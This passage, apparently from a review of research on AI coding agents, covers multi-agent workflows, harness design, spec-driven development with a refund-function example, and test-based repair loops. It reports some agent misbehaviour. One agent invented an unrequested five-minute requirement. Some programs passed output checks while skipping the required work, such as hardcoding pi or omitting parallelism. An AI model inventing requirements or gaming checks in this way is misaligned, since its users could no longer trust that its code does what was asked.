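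The tests did much less to reduce logic errors. GPT-4o mini had 51 failures from wrong logic with the testing stage and 50 without it, DeepSeek had 52 and 53, and Claude had 43 and 39. The tester probably shared many of the developer's misreadings.

The excessive input checks must come at least partly from parts of the process other than testing, perhaps from asking a model repeatedly to improve the same work. The tester's instructions did ask for tests of error conditions, but overly strict checks were about as common when the researchers removed the testing stage, and for DeepSeek they doubled from 6 to 12.

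### Where did dividing the work help?

Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, found a large gain from splitting a job between two agents. They asked models to write programs that plan work in factories and warehouses. In one problem, a bottling plant has to choose the order of 11 batches of drinks, and the time it takes to clean the filling machine depends on which flavour comes next. The program states the rules in a form that a solver, a separate program from IBM, can use to search for the best order.

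The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the model answered a direct request. In the second, a single agent could look up the documentation of the solver's Python library before it wrote the program. In the third, one agent wrote a mathematical formulation, database queries and a plan, and another agent with access to the same documentation turned them into code. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each attempted six problems three times, which gave 54 programs for each arrangement. A program counted as correct only if it ran without an error and reached the same result as the researchers' own solution.

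| | Direct request | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct as written | 8 (14.8%) | 18 (33.3%) | 32 (59.3%) |
| Correct after researchers fixed coding errors | 37 (68.5%) | 42 (77.8%) | 42 (77.8%) |
| Average tokens per program | 12,000 | 440,000 | 730,000 |

Only the agents had the documentation, so the rise from 14.8% to 33.3% doesn't measure the effect of a workflow. Comparing one agent with two is a better test. If the 54 programs were independent, the gain of 26 percentage points would have a 95% interval of about 8 to 44 points, but the real uncertainty is greater because there were only six problems. Still, two agents did better than one with each of the three models and on each of the five problems that at least one arrangement solved.

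The second row of the table shows that one agent and two agents did equally well when the researchers repaired the coding errors but left the formulation unchanged. Dividing the work therefore helped the agents write code that ran, but didn't improve their understanding of the problem. Of the single agent's 54 programs, 29 stopped with an error, compared with 14 for the pair. In both arrangements, the most common failure was at an import, before the program had defined any of the rules. A typical mistake was to import a real function from the wrong part of the library.

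Ordinary coding agents would discover most such mistakes by running the program, but the researchers deliberately didn't allow this. Across all three arrangements, 89 of the 104 incorrect programs stopped with an error message or were visibly unusable. With a chance to run and repair its program, a single agent might have caught up with the pair. The pair also used 66% more tokens, and a single agent might have benefited just as much from an instruction to write the same plan first. (Xu and colleagues' proof, described earlier, gives a reason to expect this.)

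In *CodeTeam*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a larger team the larger task of building a whole software project from a written description. Four architects propose designs, and a "chief technical officer" selects one and turns it into a contract that lists every file, the functions it offers to other files and the developer responsible for it. Developers write the files, and a quality assurance role writes temporary tests and sends failures back for repair, for up to three rounds.

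The system was tested on NL2Repo-Bench, where the task is to write 104 Python libraries and each attempt is graded with the original library's tests. Every system used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from August 2026, and made five attempts per library. The comparison included CodeS, which outlines the project, then each file, and then fills in the code. It also included adapted versions of ChatDev and MetaGPT, which show how the older role-based designs perform with a recent model.

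| System | Tests passed (%) | Median computing time (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | 33.3 | 0.8 |
| ChatDev, adapted | 39.5 | 7.2 |
| MetaGPT, adapted | 40.7 | 8.5 |
| CodeS | 43.3 | 7.0 |
| CodeTeam | 48.2 | 30.0 |
| Single agent, extra computing time | 45.8 | 29.8 |
| CodeS, extra computing time | 46.1 | 29.8 |

CodeTeam passed 5.0 percentage points more of the tests than CodeS (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 7.8), but it used over four times as much computing time. When CodeS had about the same amount of time, the difference shrank to 2.2 points. CodeTeam led a single agent with that much time by about 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues give no intervals for these last two comparisons. One agent with enough computing time gains 12.5 of the 14.9 points that CodeTeam gains over a single request, so most of that advantage doesn't require a team.

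Wang and colleagues tested which parts of CodeTeam helped by removing or changing them one at a time and running each version on 24 of the libraries. Testing and repair contributed most, as in the waterfall experiment. Removing the quality assurance role lowered the share of tests passed by 7.2 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.1). Replacing the contract with a direct plan lowered it by 5.3 points (1.5 to 9.1), which narrowly misses significance after correction for the number of comparisons. Using one architect instead of four lowered it by only 1.2 points, and fixing the number of developers at four made almost no difference; both intervals include zero.

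### Why do the results differ?

Correctness fell in the waterfall experiment and rose in the scheduling experiment, although both replaced a single request with a series of stages. One likely reason is that the waterfall tasks left less for the early stages to do. A ClassEval exercise already specifies each function, so the requirements document could only repeat or change those details, and the developer then worked from the design instead of the exercise. In the scheduling experiment, the description of a bottling plant contained no mathematical formulation, so the first agent had to produce one. The second agent could then concentrate on using the library.

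A written plan may help more in larger projects, where many files have to agree on the names and inputs of the functions they share. CodeTeam's contract records these, whereas a class in ClassEval fits in one file. But the results on size don't clearly show a larger benefit. In a separate comparison of how closely the generated projects matched the structure of real ones, CodeTeam led CodeS by 5.7 points on easy projects and only 2.1 on hard ones.

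The results also depend on how the code is scored. A class in ClassEval earns no credit if any of its functions fails. When Shafin and colleagues scored the functions separately, the full workflow still lowered the results of GPT-4o mini (from 69% to 55%) and DeepSeek (from 75% to 63%), but it raised Claude's from 37% to 63%. CodeTeam's gain appears only when partial solutions earn credit. No system passed all the tests for a library in any of its 520 attempts, so CodeTeam and a single request would both have scored zero if only complete solutions counted.

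All the roles in these three experiments were played by models. In the refund example, a person in accounts could correct the list of rules because they knew the company's policy. A model playing the architect doesn't know that policy, which may be why extra documents and extra architects added so little. The experiments can't show what happens when someone who knows the answer reviews the plan.

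### Do the gains survive stronger models?

The waterfall study used models that are weak by current standards. Stronger models may test their code even when no workflow requires it.

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) studied this question in machine-learning engineering, where an agent has to build a program that learns from data and makes predictions. They used tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past public competitions, so they could check whether an agent's entry would have won a medal against the human entrants. Most of their experiments used GLM 5.2, a strong open model, and gave each run 24 hours and one graphics processor.

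One study began with a model that could only write text and added components step by step. Letting the model read and edit files and run commands had the largest effect. The study then tested four rules for deciding which earlier solution the agent should improve next, or whether to start over. On 29 tasks, no rule was significantly better than another. The largest difference between rules in average rank against human entrants was 2.7 percentile points (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6).

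Finally, they dropped the rules and let one agent work in a single long session, with a few simple tools and a reminder to continue whenever it stopped. It won significantly more medals than the agents under any of the four rules. The agent built one general program and spent the rest of the run refining it, rather than searching over separate candidate solutions as some harnesses require. It used some unusual techniques and focused more on the score near the end.

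The study also compared this session with four published systems that add search procedures or several coordinated agents, giving all of them the same model, hardware and time. With GLM 5.2, the single session won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published system. On 40 scientific research tasks with Kimi K3, the single session beat the best published result in 26.7% of cases, about as often as its strongest rival, AiScientist (27.1%).

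With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of the published systems had a higher average score than the single session. The uncertainty intervals for their medal rates overlap, so this is only a hint that weaker models gain more from an elaborate harness. With GLM 5.2, model use cost about $12 per run for the single session, compared with $2 for AiScientist, because the single session kept resending its growing history. Brilliantov and colleagues designed the single session themselves, so they may have tuned it better than the other systems, although they did repair faults in those.

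*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent's harness, with the same model throughout. It ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (3,500 runs in total). The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant trend over time (rank correlation 0.21, *p* = 0.23). Token use rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

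The harness affected how often the agent produced a repair, which ranged from 52% to 94% of tasks depending on the release, but producing more repairs didn't lead to more correct ones. One update, released a day after its predecessor, left the share of solved tasks at 26% and raised token use by 52%. The project's automatic checks had approved every change in that update because they tested whether the harness ran, not how well the agent worked.

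This study provides little evidence about strong models, since the model it used activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. Many of the updates also had other aims, such as translating the interface, so they would not all be expected to improve correctness. The researchers stopped each run after ten minutes, which could penalise a slower, more careful release.

Dan and colleagues also compared harnesses on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro and found that, for open models, the choice of harness affected cost more than accuracy. Small differences in accuracy on this benchmark could easily be due to chance. For example, GLM-5.3's score of 95.6% has a 95% interval of 93.8% to 97.0%. Scores this high also leave little room for improvement.

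By contrast, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that the harness increasingly limits what agents can do. They cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent whose developers substantially improved its results on SWE-bench by redesigning how the model reads and edits files, without changing the model. This fits the findings of Brilliantov and colleagues, who saw the largest gain when a model got access to files and commands. Guo and colleagues list six jobs of a harness: supplying observations, managing context, controlling the order of work, carrying out actions, storing progress and checking results. Fixed stages and roles mostly concern the order of work, so evidence that good tools help does not show that fixed stages do.

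A stronger objection is that these experiments use tasks with clear scores. An agent in a machine-learning competition can test its predictions on data it has set aside and see within minutes or hours whether a change helped, so it doesn't need a workflow to detect a failed step. Much ordinary software work has no such score. The code contains no measure of whether a refund screen suits customers, or whether the company has thought of every case in which it owes money. A fixed stage that makes someone answer such questions might still help, even with a very capable model, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

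### How can a team introduce errors?

Several agents may also do worse than one. Brilliantov and colleagues tested this on 14 of their competition tasks. In one version, the agent could delegate work to assistants. In two others, three agents worked in parallel on the same machine, either separately or with a tool for sending messages to each other. The first column of results gives the medal rate for the entry that scored best on the agents' own checks. The second gives what the rate would have been if someone had always picked the best entry.

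| Arrangement | Medal rate, chosen entry (%, 95% interval) | Medal rate, best entry (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7 (48.2–62.9) | 60.4 |
| One agent with assistants | 45.2 (38.1–54.8) | 47.0 |
| Three separate agents | 52.4 (42.8–61.9) | 60.7 |
| Three agents with messages | 33.3 (23.8–40.5) | 53.0 |

The three agents that exchanged messages did much worse than one agent alone, and most of the drop seems to have come from choosing the wrong entry to submit. They had produced an entry good enough for a medal 53.0% of the time but submitted one only 33.3% of the time, a gap of about 20 points, compared with 5 for the single agent. Sharing a machine can't be the main cause, since the three agents that worked separately also shared one and lost little. The messaging agents may have copied flawed ways of checking their results from one another, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

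Other research also attributes failures to how agents work together. Shafin and colleagues cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) for a classification of these failures, which includes faulty system design and misunderstandings between agents. Brilliantov and colleagues read that paper and a later one as evidence that teams of agents fail because of poor coordination rather than a lack of ability in the models.

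The waterfall experiment contains some likely examples. GPT-4o mini broke an explicit instruction in the exercise in 2 cases with a direct request and in 12 with the full workflow. Conflicts between newly added code and existing code never occurred with direct requests, but occurred three or four times for each model under the workflow. The counts are small, and the researchers assigned the causes by reading the programs. But the errors fit a process in which a developer works from someone else's summary and then rewrites the code after several rounds of comments.

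In CodeTeam, developers can't see the full contents of each other's files, so they rely on short descriptions of the functions, which the system updates after each change. When Wang and colleagues stopped these updates, the structural similarity between the generated projects and the real ones fell by 2.1 points (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2). The share of tests passed also fell by 3.4 points, but the interval for that drop includes zero. A developer with an outdated description may call a function that another developer has since changed. A single agent with access to all the files could avoid this error by checking the current code.

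The contract can also lock in a design mistake. If the chosen design leaves out an essential part of the program, nobody on the team can add the missing file, because developers may not create files that the contract doesn't list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The final check doesn't reliably catch such problems either. The quality assurance role accepted 282 of 520 projects, and those passed only 55.2% of the original libraries' tests on average. The rejected projects passed 40.0%, so the check was somewhat informative, but every accepted project was still incomplete or wrong.

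## Does writing a specification first help?

In the experiments on fixed stages and roles, nobody who knew what the customer wanted corrected the early documents. Spec-driven development involves someone with that knowledge from the start. The developer and the agent write a specification, a plan and a task list before the agent writes any code. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) gives the usual reason for doing this, that teams often ship working software that misses the original intent.

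Software engineers have recommended writing specifications before code for about fifty years, but specifications took a long time to write and soon went out of date. An agent can now draft one in minutes, and the practice has spread quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub projects, and 92% of the files date from 2026.

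### What Spec Kit, Kiro and OpenSpec prescribe

The leading tools for spec-driven development are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of each.

Spec Kit has four steps: specify, plan, tasks and implement. The specification covers what the software must do and how to tell whether the result is correct. The plan covers how to build it, including which libraries to use and which files to change. The task list divides the plan into small pieces of work, which the agent then carries out. Kiro uses much the same documents, called requirements, design and tasks. OpenSpec begins with a proposal for a change and archives the documents once the change is complete.

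The tools differ more in what they require of the developer, as the documentation that Agarwal and colleagues compared shows.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Developer starts each step | Developer approves each phase | None required |
| Comparing code with specification | On request | Optional tests based on the requirements | On request |
| After the change | Team decides whether to update the specification | One specification per feature, kept current | One current specification per part of the system, plus an archive of changes |

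A developer using OpenSpec can therefore go from a request to finished code without passing a single gate.

### A specification for the refund function

A short specification for the refund function might look like this:

```
Refund when a customer cancels a monthly subscription

R1  The refund MUST be price x unused days / days in the month.
R2  The program MUST use the real length of the month (28-31 days).
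R3  The day of cancellation MUST count as used.
R4  The program MUST round the refund to the nearest cent.
R5  The refund MUST go to the customer's account as credit,
    not to the card.
R6  The program MUST reject a cancellation by anyone except
    the subscriber.

Examples at 30.00 euros:
    10 June: 20.00    10 July: 20.32    31 July: 0.00

Out of scope: annual plans.
[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: what happens to the credit if the
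customer closes the account?]
```

R2 rules out the version that treats every month as 30 days long, and a test based on the July example would catch it. R5 settles the choice between card and credit, and R6 adds the missing ownership check. The note at the end marks a decision that nobody has made yet, so that the agent doesn't make it without telling anyone. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that their team writes requirements with "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

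The plan would record the technical decisions, such as using Python's `monthrange` to find the number of days in the month. The task list might start with tests for the three examples.

Even this specification has gaps. If the price is 9.99 euros and 5 of 30 days are left, the refund is exactly 1.665 euros, and R4 doesn't specify whether the customer gets 1.66 or 1.67. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, suggests finding such gaps by giving the specification to two engineers or two models separately and comparing how their programs behave. A difference points to an ambiguity. The method misses this gap if both programs round the same way, which two models may do because models often share assumptions.

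The specification removes guesses only because somebody knew the answers. Those answers almost certainly help, since complete requirements greatly raised the success rate in the Upwork experiment. It is less clear whether a model gains anything by writing the documents itself.

### Does a model benefit from its own plan?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing a plan first helps on 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and extends its own earlier code without seeing the tests. One prompt only asked the agent to solve the problem, and another required a written plan first. The table gives the percentage of stages at which the code passed every test, including those from earlier stages, and the percentage at which it passed the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification states or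 shows explicitly.

| Model | Every test, no plan | Every test, plan first | Core tests, no plan | Core tests, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2 | 8.2 | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 62.8 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 8.2 | 66.8 | 67.3 |

Planning made almost no difference to the core test results and lowered the stricter score by 3.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, from 29 stages to 16. An early mistake can make every later stage of the same problem fail, so a few early mistakes could account for much of this. Still, there is no sign that planning made the code more correct.

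Planning first made the code better organised. Orlanski and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.5, the share of a program's complexity in very complex functions fell from 49% to 29%. The plans raised the cost per stage by about 3% to 15%, depending on the model.

Every stage of *SlopCodeBench* already came with a written specification, so the plans could only cover how to build the program. The benchmark therefore tests planning more than stating requirements. When Liu and colleagues left requirements out of the instruction, a plan didn't raise the completion rate either.

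Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, came closer to testing the whole method. They had agents add 32 features to five open-source projects, building each feature in four ways, for a total of 128 runs. The agent went straight to the code in half the runs, and in the rest it followed Spec Kit and first wrote a specification, a plan and a task list.

Half of each group also had extra checks. Before each phase, the harness searched the project for relevant files and conventions. After each phase, it checked the result, for example by confirming that the files named in the plan existed. Taghavi and Bhavani added these checks because a plan can be coherent and still rely on functions that the project doesn't have.

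Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated the finished code from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Without added checks | With added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the code | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Specification, plan and tasks first | 3.51 | 3.66 |

Without the added checks, the documents raised the average rating by only 0.05, even though those runs had 90 minutes instead of 40. Ratings rose in three of the projects and fell in two. In Airflow, a system for scheduling data jobs, the rating fell from 3.75 to 3.35.

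The checks helped more in the runs that had documents to check, and that gain of 0.15 was statistically significant. But people who compared six pairs of code without knowing which version was which did not share the model's preference. They cast 19 votes for the version without the added checks, 8 for the version with them and 33 for a tie. The projects' own tests can't be used to tell which version was better, because almost all of them passed in every setup.

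Taghavi and Bhavani also report results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks. Their system solved 56.5% without the added checks and 58.2% with them. The agent skipped the specification, plan and task list in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show whether specifications help. The difference is about five tasks, which could well be chance.

The experiment left out plan review, an important part of spec-driven development. The harness approved every plan automatically, so nobody could correct a wrong assumption before the agent started coding.

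### Where the specification adds information

A model can also write a useful specification when it first has to find out how a program behaves. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent has to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Documentation rarely covers everything, such as the exact error message for a missing file, so the agent has to discover many details by running the program.

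Normally, one agent switches between trying the original program and writing code. *SpecFirst* splits these jobs between two agents. The first only explores the program and records what it finds under six headings: overview, options, input, output format, errors, and edge cases. The second writes the code from the documentation and this specification, and can still run the original program when something is unclear.

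This raised the test pass rate by 6.9% to 21.3% across four models of very different ability, and the gain was statistically significant for each of them. The agents also explored more of the original program's behaviour and started writing code earlier. Complete success remains rare on this benchmark, where frontier models working in the usual way rebuild fewer than 1% of the programs.

A failure by the ordinary single agent suggests why the separation helps. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to rebuild gomplate, a program that fills in text templates. On its fourth turn, it read a list of all gomplate's function groups. Six of the groups never came up again in the remaining 25 turns, and the finished program left them out, which made 126 tests fail. ChatGPT similarly dropped the `Yield` methods in the conversation described earlier. A separate document can't prevent such omissions entirely,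 but it keeps the list available when the conversation grows or the harness shortens it.

Some of the gain may come from extra work, because the exploring agent has up to 1,000 turns of its own. But InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* reports a similar pattern, in which the outcome changed when a model wrote the code from a finished specification in a fresh step instead of receiving the specification as part of a prompt.

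ProgramBench is also an unusually favourable setting for exploration, because a model can run the original program to check any question about its behaviour and immediately get the correct answer. New software has no original to run, so exploration can't show whether the company wants to issue refunds as credit if nobody has written that down.

### What if the harness can run the specification?

An agent can ignore a specification like any other text. *CODESPEC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a specification made of checks that the harness can run. The tasks come from FeatureBench, where an agent adds a feature to an existing project. The instructions average 4,800 words, and a solution needs about 800 lines of code.

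The agent first splits the instructions into separate requirements. For each one, it works out which parts of the project have to work together and looks for evidence in the existing code that they can. It then writes two kinds of check. Structural checks test whether the necessary functions exist, call each other and pass on the right data. Behaviour checks run the code and examine its output, its handling of unusual inputs and the changes it makes to stored data. In the refund example, a structural check could confirm that the cancellation page passes the refund to the customer's account, and a behaviour check could confirm that the amount for 10 July is 20.32. The harness runs the checks as the agent works and reports any failures.

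The table shows an ablation on 30 tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Version | Tests passed (%) | Tasks fully solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specifications | 62.6 | 7 | $0.09 |
| Structural checks only | 64.0 | 6 | $0.13 |
| Behaviour checks only | 66.6 | 7 | $0.16 |
| Both | 70.7 | 9 | $0.18 |

The gain of 8.1 points is promising but uncertain, since each percentage has a standard error of 5 to 6 points. The complete system solved only two more tasks than the version without specifications, at twice the cost. That version's figures are identical to those of Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple coding agent in the main comparison, so the ablation seems to compare two different agents, which may differ in more than the use of specifications.

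On the full set of 200 tasks, CodeSpec passed 49.9% of the tests and Mini-SWE-Agent 43.4%. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 14 points, though it is probably narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks. CodeSpec fully solved 28 tasks and Mini-SWE-Agent 25. (On a subset of 100 tasks, the published table has Mini-SWE-Agent solving more, 24 against 17. The text claims the opposite, so the 24 may be a misprint.)

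Wang and colleagues also gave the agent the same kind of design as ordinary text instead of runnable checks, which helps separate the effect of a specification's content from that of its form. The agent did about equally well with either version when the instructions were shorter than 3,000 words. When the instructions were 3,000 to 5,000 words, it passed 71.8% of the tests using runnable checks and 43.8% using text. These length groups contain few tasks, so the size of the gap is unreliable.

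One task concerned MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments. With the text version, the agent identified the main components but didn't connect some of them, and its code passed only 56.7% of the tests. Structural checks are designed to catch this kind of mistake, but they can't catch a misreading of the request, because the model that misread it also writes the checks.

### Do projects with better specifications have fewer bugs?

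Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, including whether the requirements were unambiguous, complete and possible to verify. Each quality was worth up to 3 points, for a maximum of 30. They then compared projects with low, middle and high scores, using data from up to 109 of them. The table gives the median for each group.

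| | Lowest third (18 or less) | Middle third (19–22) | Highest third (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes as a share of commits | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Bugs flagged per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Commits | 439 | 917.5 | 942 |

The projects with the best specifications spent a much smaller share of their commits on bug fixes. But they also had about four times as many contributors as those with the worst. A larger team may write better specifications because more people depend on them, and may have fewer bugs because more people review the code.

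The share of commits that are bug fixes also depends on how many other commits a team makes. A project with 100 fixes among 500 commits has a share of 20%. If the team adds 350 commits for new features and documentation, with no further fixes, the share falls to 11.8%. The researchers counted a commit as a fix if its message began with a word such as "fix" or "hotfix", so the share also depends on how a team words its commit messages.

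The code scanner SonarQube, which gives a more direct comparison, flagged almost as many bugs per line in the highest third as in the lowest, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the projects, better specifications were weakly associated with fewer flagged bugs (rank correlation −0.18, *p* = 0.035). Claudino and colleagues treat all these associations as hypotheses to test. Every project in the sample used specifications, so we can't tell from these results how projects without them would have done.

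A much larger study by Hill (2026) covers 88,052 pull requests in 119 projects, but its indicators of spec-driven development include a link to a reported issue or a structured description of the change. Many teams provide these without using specifications in the sense meant here. Agarwal and colleagues therefore don't consider the study's results directly comparable with research on these tools.

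Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 active projects. Most interviewees thought specifications made agents more reliable and reduced rework. But eight of the 21 had built specification tools themselves, and participants couldn't separate the benefit of specifications from the rapid improvement of the models. One thought better models explained most of the benefit, and another found direct prompting "way better" than detailed plans. A team that had used the method for months wrote on Reddit that they "couldn't prove it improved the code".

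### Can the specification itself cause problems?

The most obvious objection to writing a specification first is that it takes more tokens and time. The team on Reddit found that spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompts and took about twice as long. Defenders reply that the extra planning saves debugging later. Many of the practitioners reported this, but nobody in the study measured it. Most people write specifications for large features and skip them for small fixes, throwaway scripts and urgent repairs. About 82% of the specifications in the 266 projects describe new features.

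Teams disagree about how much structure to use. *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes one camp that relies on increasingly capable agents with minimal structure and another that prefers defined workflows and detailed specifications.

Specifications can also go out of date. Suppose the company changes its terms so that every month counts as 30 days, and a developer updates the code but not R2. An agent that later reads R2 might "correct" the code back to the old rule. A check that compares the code with the specification can show that they differ, but not which one is right.

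How quickly this happens depends partly on what the specification contains. Developers using OpenSpec and Spec Kit are supposed to keep technical details out of it, yet 77.6% of the specifications that Agarwal and colleagues assessed include some. Of these, 75% name things such as functions, files or library versions, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. One remedy is to put these details in the plan and treat the plan as temporary. Some teams instead discard the whole specification after the change and rely on tests or design notes, but they then lose the written reason for the rule.

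It is hard to tell how many specifications are out of date. In the 266 projects, 81.5% of the files have only one recorded commit. Some may have been neglected, but many were never supposed to be updated, because OpenSpec writes a new file for each change and archives it afterwards.

If a specification is wrong, every program built from it will be wrong in the same way. Monperrus accepts this and concludes that people should review the specification instead of every line of code. In one demonstration, Claude Code built a small coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then built a working version of itself from the same text. If code is that easy to replace, correcting the specification also corrects every later version. But this was one simple program, checked by hand, and the model was probably already familiar with coding agents. It is unclear whether the approach works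 for a large billing system.

The objection most relevant to missed requirements is that the agent usually drafts the specification, so a wrong assumption can end up in the specification, the code and the tests. Writing the assumption down may also make it look more authoritative. WiLine's *Spec-Driven Development*, a company blog post, describes a project in which Spec Kit's agent invented a five-minute limit as a success criterion. Nobody had asked for the limit, but it remained a requirement until a person objected.

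A careful reader could catch such inventions, but many drafts aren't read carefully. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had another agent review them. In the 266 projects, 98.3% of the specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines, though people may also have discussed the files elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that a person at least write or approve the acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished software must meet. In the refund specification, that would mean checking six rules and three examples.

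Some developers, however, found an agent's draft useful because it was wrong or incomplete. Reading it showed them how the agent had understood the request and what they hadn't yet decided. The main benefit may therefore come more from making the developer think before delegating the work than from the document itself.

Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether writing a specification first helps. On the same tasks, some developers would write a specification and give it to the agent, some would write one but withhold it, and others would write none. If withholding the specification made no difference, a short planning conversation might work just as well.

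## Do tests, type checks and proofs catch the errors?

A specification prevents errors only if someone or something compares the program with it. A computer can do much of this comparison by running tests, checking that each part of the program receives the right kind of data, or checking a mathematical proof.

### What does each round of repair add?

When a coding agent repeatedly writes, runs and repairs code, a round helps only if it gives the model new information.

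Suppose an agent's first refund function calls `calendar.days_in_month`. Python raises an error because the calendar module has no such attribute, so the agent knows which name is wrong and on which line. The agent replaces the call with the number 30. The program runs, but a test for 10 July fails, and the output shows that the function returned 20.00 instead of 20.32. The agent switches to `monthrange` and the test passes, after which running it again gives the agent no new information.

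*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) measured the effect of the early rounds by giving models a compiler. Faulty solutions fell from 948 to 334. Undefined references fell by 87% and syntax errors by about 75%. The benefit depended on how well the model could interpret the compiler's messages.

Some models don't use the loop even when they can. In *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?*, Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026) had five open models write programs for seven mathematical problems, such as multiplying large matrices. For each problem, each model wrote one ordinary program and four parallel ones, which split the work into tasks that run on several processor cores at once, for a total of 175 programs. The models could compile their code and compare its output with a small example.

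Of the 108 programs that an agent had built at least once, 90 gave the right results on new, larger inputs, compared with only 5 of the 67 that no agent had built. Much of this gap reflects differences between models. The three strongest typically built their code four to seven times per session, while the other two almost never did, and a model that compiles its code may also write better code. But agents had tried to compile only two of the 24 programs that failed to build, and ten of the 24 relied on functions or files that don't exist, which a compiler reports at once.

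The loop removed only the errors that the check could detect. Seven supposedly parallel programs by Qwen3.6 35B gave correct results but contained no parallelism. Some were plain loops, and others submitted the entire calculation as a single task. Comparing outputs can't detect this, because a sequential program computes the same numbers. Another model's program for approximating π returned the constant 3.14159... and also passed, although Bantel and colleagues counted it as wrong.

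A small example also can't trigger faults that appear only at larger sizes. One program stored the number of calculation steps as a 32-bit integer, which cannot hold the 2³² steps used in the final evaluation. The value became 0, and the program did only part of the work when it ran on more than one core.

### Which information helps an agent most?

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, measured what different kinds of information are worth to an agent that changes existing projects. They took 1,243 tasks from three benchmarks and used the developers' own solutions and tests to prepare ideal versions of five kinds:

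- a reproduction test, which fails on the old code and passes once the problem is solved
- the existing regression tests, which passed before the change and must still pass after it
- the edit location, meaning the lines that the developers changed
- the execution context, meaning the chain of function calls that leads to the problem
- API usage, meaning the functions that the solution calls, with their definitions.

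An agent then attempted the tasks with one kind of information at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Information given | Bug fixes | New features | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 13.3 | 28.4 |
| Regression tests | 29.2 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| Edit location | 37.1 | 21.6 | 39.0 |
| API usage | 37.7 | 21.2 | 50.0 |
| Execution context | 39.8 | 22.6 | 40.9 |
| Reproduction test | 67.3 | 59.5 | 70.4 |

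The reproduction test helped most by a wide margin. Regression tests helped least, probably because they only check what the change must not break. With all five kinds, the agents solved at least 97% of the tasks in each of the four model and benchmark pairings that Li and colleagues tried.

The reproduction tests were the same tests that the benchmarks use for grading, so the agents could see exactly what they had to satisfy. The researchers read 50 of the solutions, had GPT-5 examine the rest, and found no case in which an agent had written code just to fit the tests. When they replaced the test code with a plain-language description of what the software had to do, the benefit fell by only 4%. Most of the value of an ideal test therefore seems to come from the requirements it contains, which fits the Upwork experiment.

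Agents' own reproduction tests are much worse. Only 20.5% fully reproduced the problem. Another 55.5% missed some cases, 12.5% didn't reproduce it at all, and in the remaining 11.5% the agent couldn't work out how to run the project. When a model wrote the test before attempting the task with it, the success rate rose by at most 4 points. When a stronger model wrote the test, the weaker one gained 19 to 28 points and did better than the stronger model working alone.

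Error messages also vary in how much they help locate a fault. In one benchmark, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of tasks in which the faulty project crashed, where the chain of calls leading to the crash was very useful. It solved 39.9% of tasks in which the program ran but returned a wrong value, where the researchers had to record the calls themselves. Some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty between the two sets of tasks. But a crash often occurs close to the fault, whereas a wrong value may appear long after the mistake that caused it.

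### Do agents' own tests help?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

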